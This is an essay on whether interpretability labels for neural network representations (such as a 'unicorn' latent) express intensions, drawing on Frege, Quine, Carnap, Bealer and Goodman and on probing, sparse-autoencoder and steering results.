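# Whether a Neural Network's Representations Can Be Read as Concepts Without Saying What They Refer To

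## Intension, extension and what a network's representations are

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers pick out part of a network's internal state, often a vector, and attach a concept to it, such as "philosophy" or "deception". This is a claim about meaning, and it could concern either of two things that philosophers of language have long distinguished. A term's extension is whatever the term is true of, and its intension is what the term means. An intensional reading of a network is the claim that a representation inside it has a meaning that one can state without saying what, if anything, the representation denotes.

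### Extension and intension

Philosophers usually explain the distinction with an example from the German logician Gottlob Frege. "The evening star" names a bright point in the western sky after sunset, and "the morning star" names a bright point in the east before dawn. Both are the planet Venus. The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1951) used the example in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* to argue that the meaning of a name cannot be the thing it names. Astronomers had to find out by observation that the evening star is the morning star. If the two names had the same meaning, anyone who understood both would already have known this.

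A general term, such as "red" or "creature with a heart", is true of one thing, many things or nothing, rather than naming an object. Its extension is the class of all the things it is true of, and two terms are coextensive if they are true of exactly the same things. Quine's example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". Any animal that has one organ has, near enough, the other, though Quine says only that the terms are "perhaps" alike in extension. The terms still differ in meaning, since a heart is a pump and a kidney is a filter.

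In *Intensional entities*, George Bealer calls an entity intensional if it violates the principle of extensionality, which says that equivalence implies identity. Under this principle, if F and G apply to exactly the same things, they are identical. Sets obey it. The set of creatures with hearts has the same members as the set of creatures with kidneys, so they are the same set. Concepts violate the principle because the concept of having a heart and the concept of having a kidney apply to the same animals but are different concepts. Bealer also counts properties, relations, propositions, ideas and thoughts as intensional entities.

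"Creatures with kidneys have kidneys" and "creatures with hearts have kidneys" are both true, but only the first stays true with "necessarily" in front of it, since there could have been an animal with a heart and no kidneys. So something besides the extension of "creature with a heart" affects whether the sentence with "necessarily" is true. On the standard account, that something is the phrase's intension, the concept it expresses. Philosophers disagree about whether an intension is a function over possible worlds, a structured complex, or something that reduces to neither.

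Philosophers mostly agree that intension determines extension: a concept, together with the facts about the world, determines which things fall under it. Extension does not determine intension, which is a problem for anyone who labels a vector by looking at what activates it. If the animals with hearts are exactly the animals with kidneys, a complete list of them would not tell a researcher whether to label the vector "heart" or "kidney".

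Quine distrusted intensions. He accepted that meaning and extension differ, but he saw little hope of a science of meanings as objects, and complained that nobody could say "when we have two and when we have one". A philosopher who shares his doubts will want to know what would count as evidence that two labels differ in meaning.

"Intensional", with an s, means non-extensional and describes a logical feature of words and sentences. It is easily confused with "intentionality", with a t, which is the power of minds to be about things, and with "intention" in the everyday sense of a plan to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* traces the confusion to medieval logic, where the Latin *intentio* meant what philosophers now call a concept or an intension. In one of its examples, Ava believes that Hesperus (the evening star) is shining. Her belief has intentionality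 because it is about a planet. The sentence "Ava believes that Hesperus is shining" is intensional because replacing "Hesperus" with "Phosphorus", an old name for the same planet as the morning star, can make a true sentence false if Ava thinks they are different planets.

Bealer (1989) also distinguishes intensional languages from intensional entities. A language is intensional if swapping equivalent expressions can change a sentence's truth value, and an entity is intensional if it violates a principle of extensionality. An intensional reading of a network is a claim about entities, namely the contents of its representations. It does not imply that the network has a mind or intends anything.

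### How a language model holds information

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. Nearly all current models use a design called the transformer, which works in a stack of layers. The model starts with a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds something to each list. Part of what a layer adds comes from an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and part from a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each position by itself. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this:

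h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(ℓ) is the list after layer ℓ. An activation is the list at one layer and one position for one input. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A direction is a vector in that space along which some property seems to vary. If φ is a direction for the colour blue, a researcher can measure how strongly "blue" is present in an activation h by projecting h onto φ (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results), and can push the model's output towards blue things by adding a multiple of φ to h. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions in this way. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.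 It has worked well for simple measuring and steering, but researchers have also found representations that no single direction captures.

Researchers look for concepts in directions rather than in single neurons because single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The common explanation is that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A direction that changes a model's behaviour may still capture only part of how the model represents a concept. For example, researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues point out that the model may also encode refusal in other structures that nobody has yet identified.

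Three tools recur in this work.

- A **probe** is a small classifier, often a simple logistic regression, that a researcher trains to recover some property from activations, such as the part of speech of a word. If it succeeds on examples it has not seen, the activations carry information about that property.
- A **sparse autoencoder** is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a stock of many thousands, with nearly all the weights at zero for any one input. Each unit of the stock is a latent. The researcher does not choose the concepts in advance and labels a latent afterwards, commonly by looking at the text on which it is active.
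- An **intervention** changes an activation and records what the model then does. The researcher may remove a component (ablation), replace it with its value from another input (patching), or add a direction (steering).

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. The model computes its activations from the input, and they retain much of the input whether or not any later layer uses it. The probe is trained on labeled examples, so it can pick up any pattern that correlates with the labels, including one that has no effect on the model's output.

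This mattered in research on lie detection. In a 2023 paper titled *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell reported that a classifier could predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe what followed in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes of this kind generalised badly, and argued that a state carrying information is a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content. Marks and Tegmark then assembled new datasets and intervened on the relevant components to test whether the model's outputs depended on them.

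Sparse autoencoders need the same check, since many of their latents may play no causal part in the model. Quine's complaint about counting also applies to them. Changing an autoencoder's settings can split one latent into several narrower ones, and, as Williams and colleagues observe, the field lacks a principled way to choose between the coarse division and the fine one.

Barez and colleagues give a simple example of good evidence for a label. Suppose a neuron is strongly active wherever the word "blue" occurs and close to zero everywhere else, and that raising or lowering its activation moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. They would conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue. This is much better evidence than a probe provides, because it includes an intervention. One could still ask whether the neuron represents the colour or the English word.

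### Vehicle and content

That question is about what the neuron represents, so locating the neuron more precisely could not answer it. Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal state that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In a language model, the vehicle might be a neuron, a direction or a latent.

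Interpretability researchers often use the word "feature" both for a part of a network that represents something (a vehicle) and for what it represents (a content). The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in a 2024 post, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In an influential 2020 paper on image classifiers, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote that "Features are connected by weights". Weights connect parts of a network, so features there are vehicles. Elsewhere in the paper they wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads". A head is part of a dog, so features there are contents.

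Researchers can mistake evidence about vehicles for evidence about content. A researcher may know exactly which direction in which layer a vision model uses to sort dog photographs, even after showing by ablation that the sorting fails without it, and still not know whether the direction represents dogs or fluffy-looking things. Barez and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining a feature as a geometric structure in activation space, which makes it a vehicle, and a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that need not have a name in any human language.

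The standard definitions of content also raise a difficulty for an intensional reading. Williams and colleagues define content as an external condition that bears on the system's task, which can be an object, property, category, relation or proposition. The 2024 post likewise describes content as external to the model. These definitions work well enough for dogs and curves, which exist in the world.

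### A latent labelled "unicorn"

Suppose that a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on a language model and finds a latent that is active on fairy tales about one-horned horses, descriptions of certain medieval tapestries and the names of toys. The researcher labels it "unicorn". Suppose also that adding the latent's direction makes the model write about unicorns, and that removing it makes the model lose track of them in the middle of a story. The evidence that the latent is a representational vehicle is then about as strong as such evidence gets. Yet the extension of "unicorn" is the empty set, because there are no unicorns.

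If a representation's content were just its extension, this latent would have the same content as another that the researcher had labelled "centaur", because both extensions are empty. The same difficulty arises for words, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* describes one response that doesn't rely on intensions. Goodman, an American philosopher who rejected intensional entities, observed that "unicorn" and "centaur" are both true of nothing, while "unicorn-picture" and "centaur-picture" are true of different things, because both kinds of picture exist. He called a word's own extension its primary extension and the extensions of its compounds its secondary extension, and proposed that two words have the same meaning if and only if they agree in both.

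The proposal distinguishes "unicorn" from "centaur", but it also distinguishes "bachelor" from "unmarried man". The phrase "is a bachelor but not an unmarried man" is a bachelor-description but not an unmarried-man-description, so the two terms differ in secondary extension. The same construction works for any two expressions. Goodman accepted the result that no two different expressions have exactly the same meaning, and treated likeness of meaning as a matter of degree.

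A researcher could apply Goodman's move to the latent. The latent activates on text, and texts about unicorns exist just as pictures of unicorns do, so the label could be shorthand for "text about unicorns", which has a large extension. But this changes the subject from unicorns to writing. It also seems to explain the word "unicorn" by using it, although a defender can reply that people learn to tell unicorn pictures from other pictures without ever having met a unicorn.

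The researcher may instead mean what most readers would take the label to mean, that the latent's content is the concept of a unicorn, which applies to nothing. That fits the definition of content as an external property only if there can be a property that nothing has. In Bealer's classification, ante rem realists about properties hold that such a property can exist, while in re realists hold that a property has to be true of something.

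Or the researcher may mean only how the latent is connected to the model's latents for horses, horns and myths, and be using "unicorn" as a convenient name for that position in the network. Steering and ablation would give the same results in all of these cases, so the researcher cannot use them to tell which case the label describes.

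## Choosing which kind of intension to claim

A researcher who labels a latent "unicorn" and adds that the label carries no commitment about extension could mean any of three things.

- **No-instances claim:** a representation can have a content even if nothing falls under it.
- **Finer-than-extension claim:** two representations can differ in content although they are true of the same things.
- **World-independent claim:** relations inside the model are enough to fix a representation's content.

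The unicorn latent seems to illustrate every kind of intension at once, which makes the kinds easy to confuse. Each kind requires different evidence, and a researcher can accept one while rejecting another.

### How the claims come apart

Someone who thinks a representation's content is simply its extension can accept the no-instances claim. On this view, the "unicorn" latent has a content, the empty set, even though nothing falls under it. But they must reject the finer-than-extension claim, as the centaur case showed.

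An in re realist, who believes that every property is true of something, can distinguish the contents of latents that apply to the same things, but can't accept that a latent represents a property nothing has. Having a heart and having a kidney are different properties with plenty of instances, so a "heart" latent and a "kidney" latent can differ in content. But there is no property of being a unicorn, so a "unicorn" latent doesn't represent a property.

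The world-independent claim concerns what gives a representation its content. Suppose engineers train two small alarm networks, one on thermometer readings and the other on humidity readings, and the numbers happen to match, so the networks end up with identical weights. Each has an internal state that becomes active when the readings are high. It is natural to say that this state represents heat in one network and damp in the other. Anyone who says this has to reject the world-independent claim, because all the relations inside the two networks are the same. They can still accept the other two claims. The first network could represent a temperature that no room has ever reached, and "above 40 degrees" could differ in content from "too hot for the machines" even if the same rooms fit both descriptions.

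One can also accept the world-independent claim and reject the finer-than-extension claim. Suppose a model has a hundred ordered states for the numbers from 0 to 99. Someone might argue that a state's place in the ordering determines which number it stands for, and that its content is just that number. On this view, a researcher who changed the label on the state for 2 from "the number after 1" to "the only even prime" would still be attributing the same content to it.

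The finer-than-extension claim also has a weaker and a stronger version. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are only contingently coextensive, since an animal could have had one organ without the other. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" are necessarily coextensive, since any triangle with three equal sides must have three equal angles, and vice versa. Evidence that a model distinguishes the first pair does not show that it could distinguish concepts that are necessarily coextensive.

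Which of the claims a researcher can make depends on what they take an intension to be. Philosophers and logicians have given several answers.

### A way of presenting something

Frege introduced sense to explain how people could discover that the evening star is the morning star. On his view, a name has a reference, which is the object it picks out, and a sense, which is the way the name presents that object. A sentence also has a sense, which is a thought, and a reference, which is a truth value, either the True or the False.

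A researcher who wants to attribute senses to a model needs to know when two senses are the same. In a 1906 letter to the philosopher Edmund Husserl, Frege wrote that logical analysis was impossible without an objective criterion for recognising a thought as the same again. But his formal system contains no such criterion, as Bentzen (2020) points out in *Sense, reference, and computation*. The nearest thing in Frege's writings is what Bentzen calls the equipollence principle, which says that two sentences express the same thought if anyone who accepts either as true must immediately accept the other. Bentzen extends this to names, so that two names a and b have the same sense if, for every predicate P, anyone who accepts P(a) must immediately accept P(b), and vice versa. "The morning star" and "the evening star" fail this test, because someone who doesn't know they are the same planet may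 accept that the Sun lights up the morning star but deny that it lights up the evening star.

The weak point is the word "immediately", which Frege never made precise. He thought that x² − 4x and y² − 4y have the same sense, which suggests a strict standard. But he also claimed that the two halves of one of his axioms have the same sense, though they look quite different. If the standard were loosened to logical equivalence, every true identity of arithmetic would express the same thought as a trivial one like 5 = 5, and sense would no longer explain why some identities are informative.

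In a language model, an obvious candidate for the sense of a word is the vector the model computes for it. But a transformer computes a different vector for each context. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the example of "play" in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". If every vector were a sense, a word would have a sense for each context, which is far too many. The researcher would have to sort the vectors into groups, and the equipollence principle suggests how. Two states present Venus in the same way if the model accepts the same things about Venus in both. The researcher would then have to decide what counts as a model's accepting a sentence, and what counts as accepting it "immediately", as the principle requires. "Immediately" might mean "without writing out any intermediate steps", but the researcher would have to choose that meaning because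 Frege's theory doesn't supply one for models.

If names don't have descriptive senses, it is unclear what sense a researcher attributes to a latent by labelling it with the name of a person or a city. The philosophers Keith Donnellan and Saul Kripke argued that names don't have such senses, because people can use a name to refer to somebody without knowing any description that fits only that person.

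A claim about Fregean sense still involves extension, because a sense is a way of presenting a referent and determines what that referent is, if there is one. Frege allowed senses without a referent. His example was "the least rapidly convergent series", which is intelligible although provably no such series exists. He regarded such expressions as a defect in a scientific language. Gareth Evans, a later philosopher in Frege's tradition, doubted that there could be a way of thinking of a particular object if the object did not exist. A researcher who attributes a Fregean sense to a latent for "Sherlock Holmes" therefore takes a side in an ongoing dispute about whether such a sense can exist without a referent.

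### A function from possible worlds to extensions

In 1947 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave an account of intension that became the basis for much of formal semantics. Bealer counts Carnap as a precursor and attributes the developed version to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been, and the actual world is one of them. The intension of a term is a function

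f: W → extensions

where W is the set of possible worlds and f(w) is the class of things that the term is true of in world w. For "unicorn", f gives the empty set at the actual world and a class of one-horned animals at some other worlds. For "centaur" it gives the empty set at the actual world and different animals elsewhere. The functions differ, so the intensions differ. "Heart" and "kidney" come out different for the same reason. A proposition is a function from worlds to truth values.

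The function for "unicorn" does not require actual unicorns, but it consists partly of unicorns in other worlds. Bealer objects to any theory truly committed to things that do not actually exist, and in *Fine-Grained Type-Free Intensionality* (1989) he puts the point as an intuition that whatever is real is actual. He also finds it implausible that a colour or a smell is a function, or that a person who is aware of being in pain is aware of a set of possible worlds.

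Saying that an object has a property also takes an extra step. A function of this kind takes a world as its input, so we can't apply the function for "bright" directly to Venus. We first have to apply it to a world, which gives the class of things that are bright there, and then ask whether Venus belongs to that class. Applying the function to a world is called extensionalization. Jespersen argues in *Predication and Extensionalization* that anyone who treats properties as functions needs some device for it.

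The account cannot distinguish concepts that necessarily have the same extension. "Equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" apply to the same things in every world, so the account gives them the same function as their intension. Yet a student can know that a triangle is equilateral before learning that its angles must be equal. The account also treats all concepts that nothing could satisfy, such as "round square" and "largest prime number", as the same concept, because they all get the function that gives the empty set in every world.

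Carnap knew that his intensions were too coarse for sentences about belief, so he proposed a stricter relation, which holds when two expressions are built in the same way out of parts with the same intensions. Max Cresswell later took concepts and propositions to be ordered structures whose elements are functions of Carnap's kind. Bealer objects that the order in such structures is arbitrary. The proposition that you are running could be a list with you first and running second, or the reverse. Seeing you run gives no reason to prefer either list, but if propositions were lists, this one would have to be one or the other.

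Bealer has another argument, about existence. It seems true that, for every x, necessarily, for every y, it is either possible or impossible that x = y. Suppose the proposition that x = y is an ordered set with x and y among its elements. A set exists only if its elements do. If the first claim is about sets that exist in each possible world, it implies that x exists in every world, so nothing could have failed to exist. If it is about sets that exist in the actual world, it implies that everything that could exist already does. Both conclusions are false, so Bealer rejects the idea that the proposition is such a set.

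In a network, the counterpart of Carnap's function is a representation's activity over all the inputs it could receive, including those that no dataset contains. Suppose that a "heart" detector and a "kidney" detector are active on the same scans of real animals. A researcher can make an artificial scan of an animal with a heart and no kidneys and check whether the detectors respond differently. If they do, they differ in intension in Carnap's sense, even though they respond alike to real animals. This is probably the easiest version of the finer-than-extension claim to test. The test works only for contingently coextensive concepts. It can't separate "equilateral triangle" from "equiangular triangle", because nobody can draw a triangle that is one and not the other.

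Text inputs are also a poor substitute for possible worlds. A document can contain the word "equilateral" without the word "equiangular", so two latents in a language model may easily activate on different documents. That difference might only reflect the two words, and the researcher would need some other reason to think that the latents represent two ways of thinking about a shape.

### A procedure

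The logician Yiannis Moschovakis proposed that the sense of an expression is the algorithm that computes its reference. "3 + 4" and "10 − 3" both refer to 7, but they require different calculations. Bentzen develops a related idea of the logician Per Martin-Löf, who built on work by the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which the sense is a program and the reference is the value it computes. The rules of the programming language simplify the program one step at a time until a value is left. Applied to 2, the program "add one to x" becomes 2 + 1, then 3.

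This account separates concepts that Carnap's account treats as the same. Checking whether a triangle's sides are equal and checking whether its angles are equal are different procedures, although they give the same result for every possible triangle. The account also fits the no-instances claim. A procedure for recognising unicorns can exist even if its result is always "no", and a search for the largest prime number is a definite procedure even though it never finishes.

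Researchers have found neural networks that produce the same answers by different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, studied small networks that had learned addition modulo a fixed number p, in which sums wrap round as hours do on a clock face. Such a network places each number a on a circle, at an angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/p. Some of the networks then used the "clock" algorithm, which multiplies coordinates of the two inputs to obtain the angle of the sum:

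cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Others used the "pizza" algorithm, which takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The bracket on the right depends only on a + b, and the factor in front of it can only stretch, shrink or reverse it. So the midpoint always lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends on the sum, and the network can work out the answer from that line. Modest changes in the architecture and training settings affected which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran several in parallel.

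The two kinds of network agree on the answer, but their scores differ. When a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is close to zero, the midpoint is close to the centre, and the pizza algorithm gives a weaker signal. Its scores for the right answer therefore vary with a − b, unlike those of the clock algorithm. The networks compute the same function if one counts only the answer, but not if one counts the scores as well.

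Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a more visible difference. Each of their networks took the coordinates of a pixel and returned its colour, so each network drew one picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and the software bred new networks from their choices. The researchers then used ordinary gradient training to make other networks draw nearly the same pictures. Changing a single weight in Picbreeder's skull network could open the skull's mouth, whereas similar changes in the trained network mostly distorted the picture. Although both networks draw a skull with a mouth, a researcher could reasonably label a part of the first "mouth" and might find nothing in the second that deserved the label. The researchers suspect that large models have similarly disordered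 representations, but they studied only tiny networks that each drew one picture.

Differences like these support a finer-than-extension claim only if a difference in method is a difference in content. One could reply that the clock and pizza networks represent the same sum and differ only in their vehicles. A defender of the procedural account has to say that they differ in sense. An awkward consequence is that latents labelled "philosophy" in two models would share an intension only if the models computed them in the same way. It is also hard to say exactly how much two computations can differ and still count as the same, which is Quine's complaint about counting meanings again, although two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons presumably run the same algorithm.

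A procedure also does not determine what its inputs stand for. A network that adds modulo 12 might be adding hours or months, and the algorithm would be the same. So a researcher who identifies intension with procedure can find the procedure by studying the model, but may need to look outside the model to learn what the procedure is about.

### Conceptual role

A representation's conceptual role is the pattern of relations and inferences that connects it to the other representations in the same system. For "unicorn", the pattern includes the inference from "this is a unicorn" to "this has one horn", and a connection to horses. In a network, it might consist of the distances between one vector and the others, and the effects that changing one has on the rest. The definition mentions no instances, and two representations that apply to the same things can have different roles. Whether a role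 is enough to give a representation its meaning is disputed. Someone using this account can describe a latent's role without settling the dispute. But if the role consists only of relations inside the model, calling it the latent's content amounts to accepting the world-independent claim.

### Properties as primitive entities

Bealer's alternative is to stop reducing intensions to functions or sets. One of his reasons is a problem with Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's theory that a property is a function from objects to propositions. Being even is being divisible by two, and being self-divisible is being divisible by oneself. For the number two, both functions give the proposition that two is divisible by two. So, on this theory, the thought that two is even is the same as the thought that two is self-divisible. But many people have thought that two is even without considering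 self-divisibility.

In Bealer's own framework, properties, relations and propositions are basic entities, and a theory describes how they behave. An intensional algebra contains a domain D, a set of logical operations on it, and a set of extensionalization functions. D contains ordinary particulars as well as properties, relations and propositions. Each extensionalization function H gives every property F a set of things, H(F), and every proposition a truth value. For example, negation and predication (the operation that combines a property with an object to make a proposition) obey these rules:

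- H(neg(p)) = true if and only if H(p) = false
- H(pred(F, y)) = true if and only if y is in H(F)

One of the functions gives the extensions that things actually have. The others play part of the role that possible worlds play for Carnap, but properties are not made out of these functions. Two members of D can have the same actual extension and still be different. Bealer's example in the 1989 paper is the property of being a round square and the property of being the thirteenth Apostle. Nothing has either property, but he takes them to be plainly distinct. The framework also allows two distinct concepts to have the same extension under every H, such as those of an equilateral and an equiangular triangle.

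Bealer's rule is to distinguish as many intensional entities as one needs to explain why swapping equivalent expressions changes the truth of some sentences. He thinks this leads to both fine-grained concepts, which serve as the contents of thought and language, and coarse-grained properties, which belong to the structure of the world. In a correct definition, the term and the phrase that defines it may express different concepts, but they correspond to a single property. This matters to interpretability researchers because they use "concept" and "property" loosely. A researcher who says that one direction represents the property of being a circle, and another the property of being a closed curve whose points are all equally far from a centre, has named the same property twice. The researcher would have to speak of concepts to say that the directions differ in content.

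Jespersen accepts that predicates stand for properties, but objects to Bealer's treatment of predication as a primitive operation that takes two primitive entities and returns a third. He prefers the view of the logician Pavel Tichý, who treated both predication and extensionalization as applying a function to an argument. Bealer would not mind being told that he leaves predication unexplained, because he thinks a proposition's being a predication or a conjunction is a basic fact that cannot be explained further.

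The more serious gap for interpreting neural networks is that the algebra describes the contents a representation might have, but nothing in it connects a particular vector with one member of D instead of another. Researchers could look for parts of a network that behave like the logical operations, such as a single transformation that turns the representation of any statement into the representation of its negation. Finding one would teach them something about how the representations are structured. They would still have to say which proposition each representation expresses, and the same structure might fit more than one assignment of propositions to representations.

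### Two formal proposals from 2026

Majkić (2026), in *Probabilistic Extension of Neuro-Symbolic AGI Robots based on Belnap's Many-sorted Intensional FOL*, applies Bealer's distinction between concepts and extensionalization functions to robots. The design uses a neural network for perception and a logic for reasoning. A fixed mapping I takes each formula of the logic to a concept, and a second mapping h takes each concept to its extension. Because only h changes as the robot learns, a word can keep its meaning while the robot's beliefs about what it applies to grow. The logic allows four truth values (true, false, unknown and inconsistent). It also distinguishes "this triangle is equilateral" from "this triangle is equiangular", so a robot can know the first and still have to infer the second.

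Majkić stipulates that each distinct neural pattern in the network corresponds to one concept in the logic. He describes no method for finding which pattern goes with which concept, reports no experiment supporting the mapping, and calls the model "still theoretical". He explains the meaning of "heavy" as the robot's own neural experience of its motors straining, and the word's reference as the object being lifted. If that is literally the meaning, then two robots with different motors could not mean the same thing by "heavy", and the distinction between vehicle and content disappears. The proposal is also not an example of the world-independent claim, because Majkić insists that a robot has to ground its concepts in its senses and movements.

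Poernomo (2026), in *A Type Theory of Sense*, does offer some data. He starts from the fact that a language model can often continue a text in several ways. He treats the text on either side of a gap as the reference, and each way of filling the gap as a sense. This is far from Frege's view, in which the reference of "the evening star" is a planet. Two fillings differ in sense only relative to an instrument, which consists of a distance measure and a threshold. The formal system has rules for combining the results of different instruments. If an instrument separates two items, every finer version of it does too, and if it doesn't, no coarser version does.

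So one instrument can connect what another separates, as long as it is neither the same instrument nor a finer version of it. Poernomo uses this to explain why it was a discovery that the evening star is the morning star. Observers had separated the two by the time and place of each sighting. Astronomers later connected them using a different kind of measurement, which did not undo the earlier separation. He defines the reference of a name as the group of states that some chosen, sufficiently coarse instrument cannot separate, and Venus itself is not part of the definition.

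In a small example, Poernomo gave GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model from 2023, the sentence "We met them near the bank, just before sunset" and collected continuations. He used a separate embedding model to turn each one into a vector, and measured the distances between the vectors. Of four continuations that he picks out, two concern a financial bank and are 0.585 apart, and two concern a riverbank and are 0.455 apart. Every distance between a financial continuation and a riverbank one is above 0.60. A threshold of 0.60 therefore gives two groups, while 0.40 leaves all four separate and 0.70 puts them all in one group.

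In the full pilot he sampled 300 continuations of this sentence and 300 of each of two others in which the meaning of "bank" was clear. He scored each continuation by how much closer it was to a financial reference text than to a river one. The scores for the ambiguous sentence fell into two clusters, one of them close to the average for the river sentence. The scores for the river sentence formed one cluster, but those for the financial sentence also formed two, so two clusters alone did not show that a sentence was ambiguous. Poernomo had also chosen the ambiguous sentence from several candidates because its continuations divided most evenly.

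He then fixed the text on both sides of the gap and sampled 200 fillings for each of three endings. The average score was −0.145 with a neutral ending, +0.001 with an ending about a bank manager unlocking doors, and −0.223 with one about a boat drifting downstream. A second sampling method put the three averages in the same order. But his criterion requires the fillings to form separate groups that are stable over a range of thresholds. With the neutral ending they did not, so he does not claim to have found a fork, his term for two fillings that an instrument has separated.

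The results show that context narrows the meaning of an ambiguous word, which is much weaker than what an intensional reading requires. Poernomo used one model's vectors to measure text that another model had produced, and did not examine the activations of the model that produced it. A bigger problem is that the two readings of "bank" already differ in extension, since financial banks and riverbanks are different things. Separating them is therefore not evidence for the finer-than-extension claim, which requires a case where the extension stays the same.

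Names for Venus provide such a case, and Poernomo ran a first pilot on them. He expected the model to distinguish the names as presentations of the planet but treat them alike when stating facts. That pattern did not appear. The model gave Venus's distance correctly every time and invented facts about Phosphorus, yet when he asked directly, it agreed that the names stood for the same object. The model might have two ways of representing one planet, or it might equally have known little about a rare name that is also the name of a chemical element. Poernomo presents the empirical work as a pilot and says that the logic does not depend on it.

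The table sets the five accounts against the claims with which the section began.

| Account of intension | No-instances claim | Finer-than-extension claim | World-independent claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fregean sense | Yes for Frege, though Evans doubted it for senses of particular objects | Yes, but with no precise test for sameness of sense | Left open |
| Function from possible worlds | Yes, at the price of merely possible instances | Only for contingently coextensive concepts | No support, since the function's values are classes of things outside the model |
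| Procedure | Yes | Yes, including necessarily coextensive concepts, if a difference in method is a difference in content | In part: the method is internal, but what the inputs stand for may not be |
| Conceptual role | Yes | Yes, wherever the roles differ | Yes, if internal relations are enough for meaning |
| Primitive properties and propositions | Yes | Yes for concepts; coarse-grained properties are the same if necessarily coextensive | Left open |

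## Attaching a label to a representation and checking what it rests on

Whichever account of intension researchers adopt, they still need a way to choose a label for a vector, such as "references to philosophy". They can collect the text that activates a latent or train a probe, and both methods rely on a sample of inputs. They can also decode the vector into words, or amplify it and see what the model writes. These methods rely on other evidence and can lead to a different label for the same vector.

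### How a vector gets its label

The most common way to label a latent is to run the model over a large collection of documents, record how active the latent is on every token, and keep the passages with the highest values. A person or another language model then reads these passages and writes a phrase for what they share. The label rests on a skewed sample of instances, because the passages leave out most of the weak activations.

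Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, notes that one can define "metro" extensionally by pointing to every metro system on earth. Someone who labels a latent from its top-activating passages starts such a list, stops after a few items, and writes down a property instead.

With a probe, the researcher picks the concept first and trains a classifier on inputs that do and don't fall under it. The evidence is again a sample of instances, now with non-instances as well. *Neural Networks and Denotation* (Allen, 2021) gives a formal version. A property is a set φ of possible inputs to the network. A group of neurons denotes φ with threshold t if a second model, trained on those neurons' activations, can tell the inputs in φ from the rest with a performance above t. Because a property is just a set of inputs, "White's pieces are worth more than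 Black's" and "Black's pieces are worth less than White's" are the same property of a chess position, and no result could favour one wording over the other.

Allen tried this on a small network that looks at a chess position and predicts which piece a human expert moved. A linear probe detected whether White was ahead in material with an accuracy of 0.77 and an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.86, which Allen counts as high accuracy. White was ahead in 76% of the positions, so a probe that always answered "yes" would have scored 0.76 and 0.86. More complex probes reached an accuracy of 0.81 on new positions. Whether the neurons "denote" material advantage therefore depends heavily on the choice of t.

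Decoding needs no sample of inputs. The last step of a language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A researcher can put a latent's direction v through the same step:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

W_U is the unembedding matrix, and LayerNorm is a rescaling. The label summarises the tokens with the highest scores in w, which are the tokens the latent most directly promotes.

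To label a latent by its effects, a researcher holds it at a high value while the model writes, then describes how the text changes. A latent that makes the model write about war when amplified may not be active when the model reads about war. Freiesleben holds that part of a network represents a concept only if it is active on instances of the concept and removing or changing it alters the concept's role in the network's predictions.

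### One latent with two labels

Neuronpedia, a public website that displays the latents of many models, has a page for latent 5417 of a sparse autoencoder that Joseph Bloom trained on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The autoencoder splits the activations entering the tenth of the model's twelve layers into 24,576 latents. Two language models labeled latent 5417 after seeing tokens and its activation on each one. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote "topics related to academic disciplines, particularly philosophy", and GPT-4o mini wrote "references to philosophy and its various branches".

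Suppose that both models saw the same passages, all of them about philosophy. Every passage about philosophy is also about an academic discipline, so both labels fit. So do "the humanities" and "words built on *philos*". More exactly, let S be the inputs on which the researcher has seen the latent active, and N the inputs on which the researcher has seen it inactive. A concept C fits the data if

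S ⊆ ext(C) and N ∩ ext(C) = ∅

where ext(C) is the extension of C over all the inputs the model could receive. Many concepts meet both conditions for any finite S and N. Whoever writes the label picks one of them, and the data do not make that choice.

More inputs can shrink the set of candidates, but only down to those that agree on every possible input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't separate. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. In their view, a label that predicts when a latent is active on new text shows that the label and the latent are associated. An intervention supports a stronger, causal claim, but it still leaves a class of possible meanings.

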